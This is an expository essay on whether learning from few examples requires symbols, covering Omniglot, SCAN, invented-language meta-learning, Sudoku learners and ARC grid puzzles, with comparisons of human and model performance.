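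Lake and colleagues attributed BPL's advantage over the networks to its knowledge of how people produce characters. They also tested BPL with some of its components disabled. Limiting it to a single continuous stroke quadrupled its errors, which suggests that dividing characters into parts helps. But a version that had no preference for familiar movements and placed each stroke independently made only one more mistake in 400 trials than the full model. The rule "begin at the end of stroke 1", the clearest use of a variable in BPL, therefore contributed almost nothing to its score. Lake and colleagues concluded that a looser notion of parts may be enough for classification.

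### How a network can pass without parts

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, described a network that classifies new characters without needing strokes or a program. It turns each image into 64 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 64-dimensional space. When there is one example of each character, the network assigns a new drawing to the character whose example is nearest.

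The calculation is easy to follow in two dimensions. Suppose that the network places its single examples of three new characters at A = (1, 4), B = (4, 1) and C = (5, 5). A second person then draws A, with more of a slant, and the network places this drawing at (2, 3). The squared distances are

to A: (2 − 1)² + (3 − 4)² = 2

to B: (2 − 4)² + (3 − 1)² = 8

to C: (2 − 5)² + (3 − 5)² = 13

The network turns these distances into probabilities:

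P(A) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹³) ≈ 0.998

The network answers A and assigns almost all of the remaining probability to B. The calculation does not include the number of strokes or where they begin, and neither coordinate has to represent anything a person could name.

The hard part is putting the points in useful places, which the network learns to do from other characters. Snell and colleagues repeatedly picked 60 training characters, gave the network one example of each, and had it classify five more drawings of each. After every round they adjusted the weights to make the right answers more probable. Suppose that early in training the network put the slanted A at (3, 2). Its squared distances to A and B would be 8 and 2, so the network would answer B. The adjustment would make slant count for less. New characters vary between writers in much the same ways as the training characters, so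 a space where slant and wobble don't matter works for them too. *Gaussian Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning on Omniglot* (2017) includes a two-dimensional picture of a trained space, in which new drawings cluster around the points for their characters.

This is how a learner without built-in parts can avoid starting from pixels. Comparing images directly gave an error rate of 38.8%, while Snell and colleagues' network had an error rate of 4.0%, though on an easier 20-way test. The inner layers of such a network might still detect stroke-like pieces, but its score can't show whether they do.

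Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati (2017), in *Attentive Recurrent Comparators*, went further and reported an error rate of 1.5%, which they called "super-human". Their network compares two images by taking small glimpses of each in turn, using what it has picked up so far to choose where to look next. It only stores the example until the second drawing arrives, so it beat the human score without first forming any concept of the new character, symbolic or otherwise. If systems like this can pass the classification test, passing it is very little evidence that a network reasons with symbols.

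### Why classification was too narrow

In their progress report *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) complained that many of the new scores came from easier tests. Several groups had drawn the twenty characters from different alphabets, which made them easier to tell apart than characters from the same alphabet. They had also enlarged the training set fourfold by counting rotations of each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters. When Lake and colleagues retrained Snell and colleagues' network on the original task and data, its error rate rose from 4.0% to 13.7%. Adding the rotated characters lowered it to 6.0%.

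An easier test doesn't fully explain Shyam and colleagues' 1.5%, since they tested their network on letters from the same alphabet. However, their training included rotated characters and distorted images, and the score doesn't show how the network would have done without them.

Lake and colleagues' other objection was that these networks could do only the task they had trained on. A point at (1, 4) is enough to recognise A but doesn't specify how to draw it. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction between labelling a photograph "a bridge" and having the concept, which lets people understand "a bridge loan" or "bridging a gap between generations". The Omniglot challenge was therefore to build one model that could do all five tasks. The extra tasks are useful as evidence because the nearest-neighbour method cannot do them.

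### Judging the drawings

BPL can do all five. Lake and colleagues ran visual Turing tests to see how well it drew. Judges saw pairs of drawings, or pairs of grids of drawings, one from people and one from the computer. The researchers redrew all the strokes in the same ink so that judges could not rely on the look of the lines. A score of 50% means the judges did no better than guessing.

| Task | Judges correct, BPL | Judges correct, damaged version | What Lake and colleagues changed |
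|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of a character | 52% | 80% | Three times the normal variation between drawings |
| Films of a character being drawn | 59% | 71% | Random order and direction of strokes |
| New characters for an alphabet | 49% | 69% | No learned movements or relations |
| New characters, no alphabet | 51% | 68% | One stroke per character |

Judges caught the damaged versions fairly often, so their failure to catch BPL itself was not simply carelessness. The films come closest to testing whether BPL finds the strokes that people use. BPL did worst on them, though the judges' 59% accuracy is still not far from guessing.

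Judges can average near 50% even when many of them can tell BPL's characters from people's. In the alphabet task, the 35 judges averaged 49%, but 8 scored reliably above chance and 10 reliably below it. Those who scored below chance could also tell the two sets apart but misjudged which was which, so about half the judges noticed a difference.

The alphabet task also failed to measure style. When Lake and colleagues paired BPL's characters with the wrong alphabets, the judges still scored 49%. Some judges had assumed a computer would match the alphabet too closely, and others not closely enough. The human drawings were also simpler than they might have been. In both tasks that involved inventing characters, Lake and colleagues gave people three seconds to draw each one, because a complicated character would have shown the judges that a person drew it.

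BPL's results are good evidence that a symbolic program can draw simple characters much as people do. They don't show that people use such a program, or that a system without one would fail. In 2019 Lake and colleagues doubted that the neural networks of the time would pass, because some of the networks' drawings had blurred strokes and others varied too much or too little. But nobody had asked judges to evaluate those drawings.

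### How much learning comes before the one example

"One-shot" refers only to the number of examples of the new character. Before seeing that one example, BPL had learned from about 19,000 drawings of 964 other characters, with recordings of how people had drawn them. Snell and colleagues' network had trained on 1,200 characters in four orientations, for a total of 96,000 images. The human participants were adults who had presumably been reading and writing for years.

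Lake and colleagues thought that five alphabets were closer to a person's experience than thirty. With only five to learn from, BPL misclassified about 4% of characters, their convolutional network about 23%, and Snell and colleagues' network about 30%. BPL needed less training, but its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes and that strokes attach to one another. It also had the pen recordings, while the networks had only images. The comparison therefore combines the effect of symbols with the effects of extra knowledge and extra data. Lake and colleagues defended the built-in knowledge by arguing that people never learn anything from scratch either.

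Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, took the opposite approach and asked how far a system could get with no earlier training. Their program treats the ink in one image as a scatter of dots and covers it with ten overlapping blobs, each a two-dimensional bell curve. Scattering fresh dots from the same blobs gives a slightly fuller version of the character. To compare two characters, the program lines them up and calculates

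similarity = matching dots − 1.4 × unmatched dots

The blobs are parts of a sort, and they have positions, but the program has no strokes and no rules for joining them.

The program was right 71.0% of the time on 20-way classification within an alphabet. Zou and Kurtz call this good but not excellent, and compare it with 8.9% for a simple measure of distance, which is a weak baseline. The direct image comparison in the 2015 experiment also needed no training and was right 61.2% of the time, so the blobs seem to have added perhaps ten percentage points.

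Zou and Kurtz had better results with drawing. They made 500 varied versions of each example from its blobs, trained a small neural network to generate similar images, and thinned those images into lines. Twenty judges identified the machine's drawings 52% of the time for new characters in an alphabet, 47.5% for characters with no alphabet, and 57.5% for new examples of a given character. Zou and Kurtz conclude that the machine's drawings were indistinguishable from people's.

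That conclusion is too strong. The 57.5% was reliably better than guessing, and in two of the three tasks the judges reliably preferred the machine's drawings, which would be very unlikely if the two sets looked the same. The study was also small, with 200 judgements per task against more than 2,300 for BPL's new examples. Given the spread of the judges' scores, the true rate in the alphabet task could be anywhere from about 45% to 59%. Zou and Kurtz also left out parsing, which they considered less central to the challenge. Parsing tests knowledge of parts most directly, and blobs have no drawing order.

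The program also has some built-in knowledge of handwriting, as Zou and Kurtz acknowledge. It assumes that a few blobs can summarise a character, and it tries small shifts and rotations when comparing two characters. Zou and Kurtz also chose the number of blobs and the penalty of 1.4 by trying several values on other characters. Still, two tuned settings are very little compared with a library of 1,250 pen movements. Even with the reservations about the judging, their result makes it harder to argue that only a system with symbols could draw convincing new characters from so few examples.

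Recent AI systems, by contrast, have trained on enormous amounts of text and images. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) tests language models that draw by writing and running code. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, met 85.8% of the requirements on a checklist for its drawings, 17 percentage points more than an image generator did. Like BPL, these agents produce a program that builds a picture from parts, but a network can write a symbolic program without reasoning with symbols itself.

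The agents also worked from written descriptions, not example drawings, so their scores don't show whether they could learn a new character from one image. In a direct test, an agent would see a single character and produce nine new drawings of it as pen strokes, and judges would compare these with nine drawn by people. Omniglot would be a poor source of characters, because it has been public since 2015 and may be in the training data. The experimenters would need to invent an alphabet, as other researchers make up words to test how people and networks learn instructions.

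## Learning made-up instructions from a few examples

Anyone who learns that "dax" is a verb can understand "dax twice" straight away. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks could do the same with SCAN, a small artificial language of commands that the networks had to translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP (turn left, then jump). SCAN's 13 words make 20,910 commands. The networks were recurrent, like the one that failed the ABA task, but most had more powerful designs.

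When Lake and Baroni chose 80% of the commands at random for training, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. But a random choice leaves little that is new in the test commands. Even with 2% of the commands in training, each half of a test command like "walk left and run twice" had already appeared there, so the network only had to join the two.

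### The missing verb

In a harder test, the training set contained "jump" by itself and every command for the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left". The test commands combined "jump" with the other words. A learner would need rules such as

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

Here x is a variable, so the rule works for "jump" as soon as the learner knows what "jump" means. The best network got 1.2% of these commands right.

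When Lake and Baroni withheld combinations of "turn left" instead, the best network scored 90%. It seems to have done better than with "jump" because LTURN also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen how LTURN fits among other actions, whereas it had seen JUMP only alone. A learner with the rule wouldn't need those extra examples. One of the successful networks also made strange mistakes, translating "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left".

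The networks might have failed because nothing in their training showed that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni tested this by adding some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With eight of them, the network got 38% of the other combinations right, and with 32 it got 88%. A learner that discovered the rule should improve all at once, so this gradual rise suggests the network was learning from similar cases.

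Researchers disagreed about how much SCAN could show. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that it does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) found that networks generalised considerably to new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right", but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), it still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) described a redesigned network that did substantially better on the "jump" test than other recurrent networks had.

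### An invented language

Lake and Baroni had suggested another remedy, which was to train a network on many small languages with similar rules so that it learned how to learn them. They tried this in 2023, and also tested people, whose success they had previously taken for granted. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught 25 adults a language of seven made-up words. The answers were rows of coloured circles. Four words each stood for one colour, and the other three were functions:

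| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | give one circle each | dax → red, wif → green, lug → blue |
| fep | repeats the circle before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | puts the second circle between two copies of the first | wif blicket dax → green red green |
| kiki | swaps what comes before it with what comes after | dax kiki lug → blue red |

Participants saw only examples, never the rules, and the meanings of the words varied from person to person. They learned each function from two demonstrations and then saw examples that combined functions. All 14 examples stayed on the screen while participants answered ten new instructions.

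One of the harder instructions was "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The examples showed that kiki applies to everything on either side of it, so the solution goes like this:

1. Split the instruction at kiki, into "wif blicket dax" and "lug".
2. Translate the left side with the blicket rule: green red green.
3. Translate the right side: blue.
4. Swap the two sides: blue green red green.

In step 4, the rule for kiki treats "green red green" just as it would treat a single circle.

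People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time. Someone guessing at random among the six colours would get a two-circle answer right 2.8% of the time, and longer ones much less often. When the answer was longer than any they had studied, people got it right 72.5% of the time. In about a quarter of their errors, people gave every word its own circle, as if kiki and blicket were colours too, which would turn the instruction above into five circles. In another common error, people forgot to swap the sides around kiki, which would give green red green blue.

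These errors seem to come from assumptions that people bring to a new language. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of instructions such as "fep fep" and "fep wif" without any examples. Seventeen of them used one circle for each word, kept the circles in the order of the words, and gave every instruction a different answer.

The 80.7% figure only includes people who were paying attention. Lake and Baroni excluded five of their 30 original participants for missing easy questions whose answers were on the screen. They also dropped 13% of the remaining answers because the participants had failed to reproduce the examples first.

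### Training on a stream of languages

The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. "Lug" might be a colour in one language and a function in the next. For each language, the network received up to 14 examples and a new instruction, and Lake and Baroni adjusted its weights to make the right answer more probable. Because the meanings changed with each language, the network could not store them in its weights and had to work them out from the examples. This training is called meta-learning.

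For the test, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network the language that people had learned. That language was not among the 100,000, even with its words and colours renamed. The best of ten trained networks got every instruction right when it always gave its most probable answer. When it instead picked answers at random according to their probabilities, its results were closer to people's:

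| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of all errors that gave each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of kiki errors that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's overall accuracy closely matches people's because Lake and Baroni trained it to. They replaced about 20% of the training answers with the kinds of mistake people make, choosing that figure to reflect people's score. A coin flip decided which of two kinds of mistake to insert, and one kind made up 56.3% of the network's own mistakes, which is closer to the coin's 50% than to people's 24.4%. A more interesting result is that the network tended to do worse on the same instructions as people did (a correlation of 0.79), though there were only ten instructions.

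Lake and Baroni also measured how well different models predicted each person's answers. A model's score was the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to those answers, so a score closer to zero is better. The network scored −358.1. A symbolic program that was given the rules and made the kinds of mistake people make scored −357.2, which is practically the same. These answers therefore give no reason to prefer the network to a set of rules with occasional mistakes. The network predicted people's guesses much better when there were no examples (−693.1 against −1,008.5). However, it had trained on other people's guesses about the same instructions, while the symbolic program had only the three assumptions.

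### Whether the training supplied the skill

An obvious objection is that the 100,000 practice languages taught the network exactly the skill that the test was supposed to detect. When Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of transformer without that practice, in the ordinary way on only the 14 examples, it got nothing right in any of ten attempts.

Lake and Baroni reply that people may need practice too. Children aren't born able to combine words as adults do, they get better at learning words as they grow, and they spend years at school learning mathematics and logic. Lake and Baroni argue only that systematicity can develop through "incentive and practice", not that children learn from thousands of random grammars.

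This is a reasonable answer to the claim that networks cannot be systematic, but it doesn't settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why minds always are. A transformer can score 0% after one kind of training and 100% after another, so its architecture alone doesn't make it systematic. Lake and Baroni would have to explain people's systematicity by what people have practised, and they leave open whether ordinary experience gives people enough of the right practice.

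The network's success is also weak evidence that it uses variables. Lake and Baroni kept the test language as a whole out of training, but a function like blicket could still have appeared in training alongside different functions. The words and colours were not new either. Eight words and six colours make 48 possible pairs, and each language assigned colours to four words, so over 100,000 languages the network would have practised each pair about 8,300 times. It could have learned to handle every pair separately, like a larger version of the links solver in the ABA task. That solver failed on new syllables, but this network can't be tested the same way because it cannot produce a symbol outside its vocabulary. However, Lake and Baroni report that the best network could infer some rules it had never practised, which is harder to explain by practice on particular cases.

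The same problem affects the network's success on SCAN. Meta-learning cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. To create changing languages, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of SCAN's words, so "jump" could mean "walk" or "run". Training therefore included commands like "jump twice", usually with some other meaning. The network also got every command wrong when the answers were longer than those in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new language resembles the practice languages, but won't by itself make a network generalize beyond them.

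### How many people learn the rule

A study of Sudoku suggests that people do not always find a rule as easily as Lake and Baroni's participants did. *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback* (Nam and McClelland, 2024) studied 271 adults who appeared never to have played. Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Participants had to fill one green cell in a highlighted row or column. The right digit was the one that could not go in any of the other empty cells there. A second digit appeared just as often in the grid but could also have gone in another of those cells, so counting digits didn't help.

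The tutorial explained one puzzle step by step without stating a general rule. Participants then did 25 practice puzzles and received explanations of their mistakes. The green cell stayed in the same place throughout, and the answers came from the same four digits. In the 64 test puzzles, Nam and McClelland changed the digits, the position of the green cell, and whether participants had to work along a row or a column.

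Only 88 of the 271 participants, about a third, met the standard for having learned the method by the end of practice. Most of the others chose between the two frequent digits and were right half the time. Of those who learned the method, about half seem to have had it by the third practice puzzle and 94% by the tenth. New digits made no detectable difference to their accuracy or speed, as one would expect if they treated the digit as a variable. Switching between rows and columns slowed them by about 25% at first and may have made them slightly less accurate, but both effects soon faded.

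*What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, an earlier report of the study by Nam and McClelland, compares these people with a neural network designed for Sudoku. The network needed about 300 different puzzles, shown tens of thousands of times in total, to match the successful learners. It then solved puzzles in new positions almost perfectly but could not solve any with new digits. Its designers had made it treat all positions alike, but not all digits. Once Nam and McClelland made it treat digits alike too, it solved those puzzles. The network generalised only where someone had built in the ability, whereas people transferred what they had learned completely to new digits and a little less smoothly from rows to columns.

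People who had taken algebra and geometry in high school were more likely to learn the method. None of the 40 people who had taken neither course learned it by the end of practice, though about 13 would have if the courses made no difference. Learners could usually explain what they did. Raters judged 79% of their descriptions valid, compared with 12% for people who had been guessing between the two digits. The link with coursework fits Lake and Baroni's suggestion that people practise too, but the study cannot show that the courses caused the success, because people who find abstract reasoning easy may be more likely to take algebra. Nam and McClelland think ability and schooling may reinforce each other.

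The sample was also unusual, because Nam and McClelland had screened out 1,714 people with Sudoku experience, and adults who have never tried Sudoku may have less practice with puzzles in general. Even so, comparing a network with "people" can give very different results depending on whether the comparison includes everyone or only those who learned the rule.

### What the networks' success implies about people

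If networks can do these things, the same abilities in people may be weaker evidence that people think with symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* about three traditional signs of symbolic thought: combining familiar ideas, producing new ones, and learning from little data. They think neural networks have made these signs look much more likely in a system without symbols, which lowers the likelihood ratio in favor of symbols.

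Language models can write, in the style of Shakespeare, a proof that there are infinitely many primes, a combination that is unlikely to have been in their training data. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Models can also learn a new task from a few examples in their input.

Learning quickly requires inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some explanations of the data over others. One learner might guess from "1,2 -> 3" that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, while another might guess "3,4 -> 3". Symbolic models have such biases because their designers choose the set of possible rules. Griffiths and colleagues describe work by McCoy and Griffiths that used meta-learning to give a neural network similar biases, so that it could learn formal languages (sets of strings defined by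 exact rules) from a few examples. Lake and Baroni froze their network's weights before the test, but in this method the weights keep changing as the network learns a new language. Training on many languages only finds good starting weights, which act like a prior, the set of beliefs a learner holds before seeing any data.

Griffiths and colleagues concede that large gaps remain between people and language models. People learn a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions and do much worse when limited to a human amount. Small changes, such as capitalisation or a misspelling, can alter a model's behaviour in ways that don't look systematic. The networks have also learned from data that symbolic systems produced, including computer code and mathematics.

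For this reason, Griffiths and colleagues suggest keeping symbols as a description of the problem a mind solves, as distinct from the process it uses to solve it. In the ABA task, the rule "third item = first item" correctly describes what the links solver does with familiar syllables, although the solver has no variables. Logic or grammar might similarly describe what people achieve without describing what happens in their heads.

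The argument's weak point is its assumption that the networks work without symbols. If a trained network has developed symbols of its own, its success is not evidence of what a system without them can do. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and one of them has since published evidence for it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's activations combine items with their positions in a regular way.

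Two letters are enough to show the idea. Let A = 1 and C = 3. Adding the two numbers gives 4 for both AC and CA, so the order is lost. But if the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), multiplying each letter by its position and adding the results gives

CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

McCoy and colleagues fitted a more general version of this formula to real networks, using long lists of numbers for both the items and their positions. They then replaced the networks' activations with the ones the formula produced. The output changed little or not at all in small networks that manipulated lists, and the method also worked on seven language models. They also edited the structure directly. When they moved "clever" from one position to another in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if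 the lawyer were the clever one.

A network might instead store a separate pattern for every word in every position. To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is good evidence that the representations are compositional. It is weaker evidence that the networks could handle a new word, because their own training presumably included many sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

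If these results hold up, the networks that Griffiths and colleagues cite are poor examples of systems without symbols, and human systematicity becomes stronger evidence for symbols again. How much stronger depends on whether the networks also apply general rules to these structures, and we can't tell this from a formula for the representations alone. Griffiths and colleagues want more studies of networks' internal workings, along with behavioural tasks that differ from anything in the training data and are equally fair to people and machines. Their examples of such tasks include Lake and Baroni's invented language and puzzles in which the solver must work out how one visual grid turns into another.

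## Solving grid puzzles from a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle of this kind, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and keep everything between them. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

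François Chollet created ARC because enough training can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and existing knowledge into skill at new tasks. A fair test must therefore control what solvers know beforehand and how much they can practise. Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand and, as Mitchell reports, initially kept 600 hidden. The puzzles involve only ideas that he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, and they use no language.

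Simple memorisation can't explain a good score on hidden puzzles with new rules, because nobody can look up the answers. But a solver can still get the right answer using a different rule from the one Chollet intended.

### Three rules that fit the same examples

Language models usually receive ARC puzzles as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. Here is a small puzzle in that form, where the answer is always a single cell:

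2 2 7 4 4 → 7

1 3 5 3 1 → 5

The intended rule is to give the colour of the middle cell. Two other rules also fit both examples, and the table shows the answer each rule gives for three new rows.

| Rule | 3 1 8 1 3 | 8 1 3 1 8 | 6 2 6 9 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle cell | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| The colour that appears once | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| The largest number | 8 | 8 | 9 |

All three rules give 8 for the first row, so a correct answer there doesn't show which one the solver used. The second row distinguishes only the largest-number rule from the other two. Only a row like the third separates all three, and a puzzle with few test grids may not include one.

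A solver that uses shortcuts like these may still be reasoning with symbols, but not as people do. "The largest number" is a variable just as "the middle cell" is, since any digit can fill either role. However, a person looking at colours wouldn't think of the largest number, because the digits are only labels for the colours.

### Asking for the rule

Many of the original ARC puzzles are hard even for people, who averaged 64% on one public set. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore provides easier puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, making 480 grids in total. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people originally scored 91% on these puzzles, the winning program from an ARC contest scored 52%,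 and GPT-4 scored 25%.

Models had caught up with people on the text version by 2025, when Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three models to state the rule in words as well as give the answer grid. Their study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, was first titled *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* They presented the puzzles as digits or images and let the models run Python code in some tests. They classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or wrong (it doesn't fit the examples). For comparison, they used the answers and rules that people working from images had given in the 2023 study.

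| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The last three columns cover only correct grids, which the models produced from text and people produced from images. All model scores in the table come from tests with Python. Without it, o3 got 77.1% right from text but only 5.6% from images. The human score of 73% is lower than the earlier 91% because Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts.

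More than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. In another puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in an overlapping stack. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which happened to work on every example.

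The comparison with people is not entirely fair, since they saw colours and so could not have used the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. When o3 worked from images, 19.3% of its correct grids still came with unintended rules, but it could use Python to convert the pictures into numbers. The human figures also leave out about 19% of correct grids, because their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Judging which rules count as intended is also partly subjective. When four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed about 85% of the time on average.

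With images, by contrast, judging the models by grid accuracy underestimated their ability to find rules. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the test grids but answered only 5.8% correctly. Many mistakes came from misreading the image, such as getting the size of the grid wrong. Asking for the rule is therefore useful even when the answer is wrong.

### Whether the model used the rule it stated

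A model could reach an answer in one way and then describe another. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each rule a model stated with the grid it produced. The two matched in 92 to 98% of the text answers, depending on the model. But a match can be weak evidence, because different rules can give the same answer. In the small puzzle above, all three rules give 8 for the first row.

Mistakes are more informative, because an unintended rule often predicts a particular wrong grid. When o3 was given puzzles as text, about half of its wrong grids came with an unintended rule. Its rules matched its grids 98% of the time, so most of these wrong grids must have been what the rules would produce. This makes it more likely that o3 was following its stated rules, though it could have chosen the answer first and then looked for a rule that fit both the answer and the examples.

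A model may not have a single rule for each puzzle. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its rule fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of the grids.

Another test doesn't depend on a model's self-reports. It replaces the ten digits with symbols such as # and &, which leaves every puzzle's intended rule unchanged but makes "the largest number" meaningless. In two runs on the original ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% with digits to 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it fell from about 23% to 15%.

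Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had adapted too closely to the digits during training. It may also have had trouble reading grids made of punctuation, which would lower its score even if it never used a numerical shortcut. Neither problem would affect a solver that treated colour purely as a variable. However, GPT-5.2 still scored more than four fifths as high as it did on the original puzzles, so shortcuts based on digits can't explain most of its success.

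### More test grids and other uses of a rule

Testing each rule on more grids can also expose shortcuts. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

Those last two percentages would be the same if the model either had the right rule or didn't, and never made mistakes in applying it. But such mistakes make the second percentage hard to interpret. A solver that knew every rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would complete all ten grids only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Qwen did much worse than that, so it probably had partial rules or shortcuts for many puzzles. Without human scores on the same task, it is hard to say how much worse than people it was.

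Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network of about 18 million weights on the examples from these puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples, it got 77.4% right and completed all ten grids in 58% of the puzzles, beating every language model in the study. One explanation is that fewer shortcuts fit all the examples when there are more of them. The result shows that a network can do well by training on many examples of each puzzle, the kind of practice Chollet wanted to limit.

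Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles requiring the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activations in Qwen. Two puzzles with the same action were closer together than two with different actions in up to 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The researchers did not alter the activations, so this doesn't show that the model uses the grouping to solve puzzles.

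A solver that has learned a rule should also be able to do more with it than complete a grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, based five such tasks on the earlier work on potemkin understanding:

- Write a program that carries out the rule.
- Judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it.
- Make up a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a pair that breaks it.
- Work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

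Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the correct grid 63 to 89% of the time on 400 public ARC puzzles, but passed all five extra tasks for only 21 to 58% of the puzzles. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time.

Even models that had already written a correct program for the rule made mistakes on other tasks. Only 21% of these wrong answers matched their program's output, so most did not come from consistently applying a slightly different rule. Beger and colleagues see this as evidence that models can state a rule correctly and then fail to use it. But they gave each task in a separate conversation, so a model could have inferred a different rule each time, and some mistakes may have been slips in copying a large grid.

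On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8% of the time. This suggests that familiarity helped the models on the public puzzles, which Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly trained on. The new puzzles may also be harder. Beger et al. checked only that at least one colleague could complete each test grid, and didn't give people the five extra tasks.

### Scores on the newer puzzles

Models now do very well on the standard task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. In 2024, the best program in the ARC Prize contest scored about 54% on ARC-AGI-1.

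ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players must discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human action count comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that needs 20 actions where this person needed 10 scores 25%. People solved all 135 games, while the best models at release scored below 1%.

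Scores have since risen quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when the conversation gets long.

| Model | Date | Tested by | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
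| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | ARC Prize | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | ARC Prize | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ARC Prize | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ARC Prize | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

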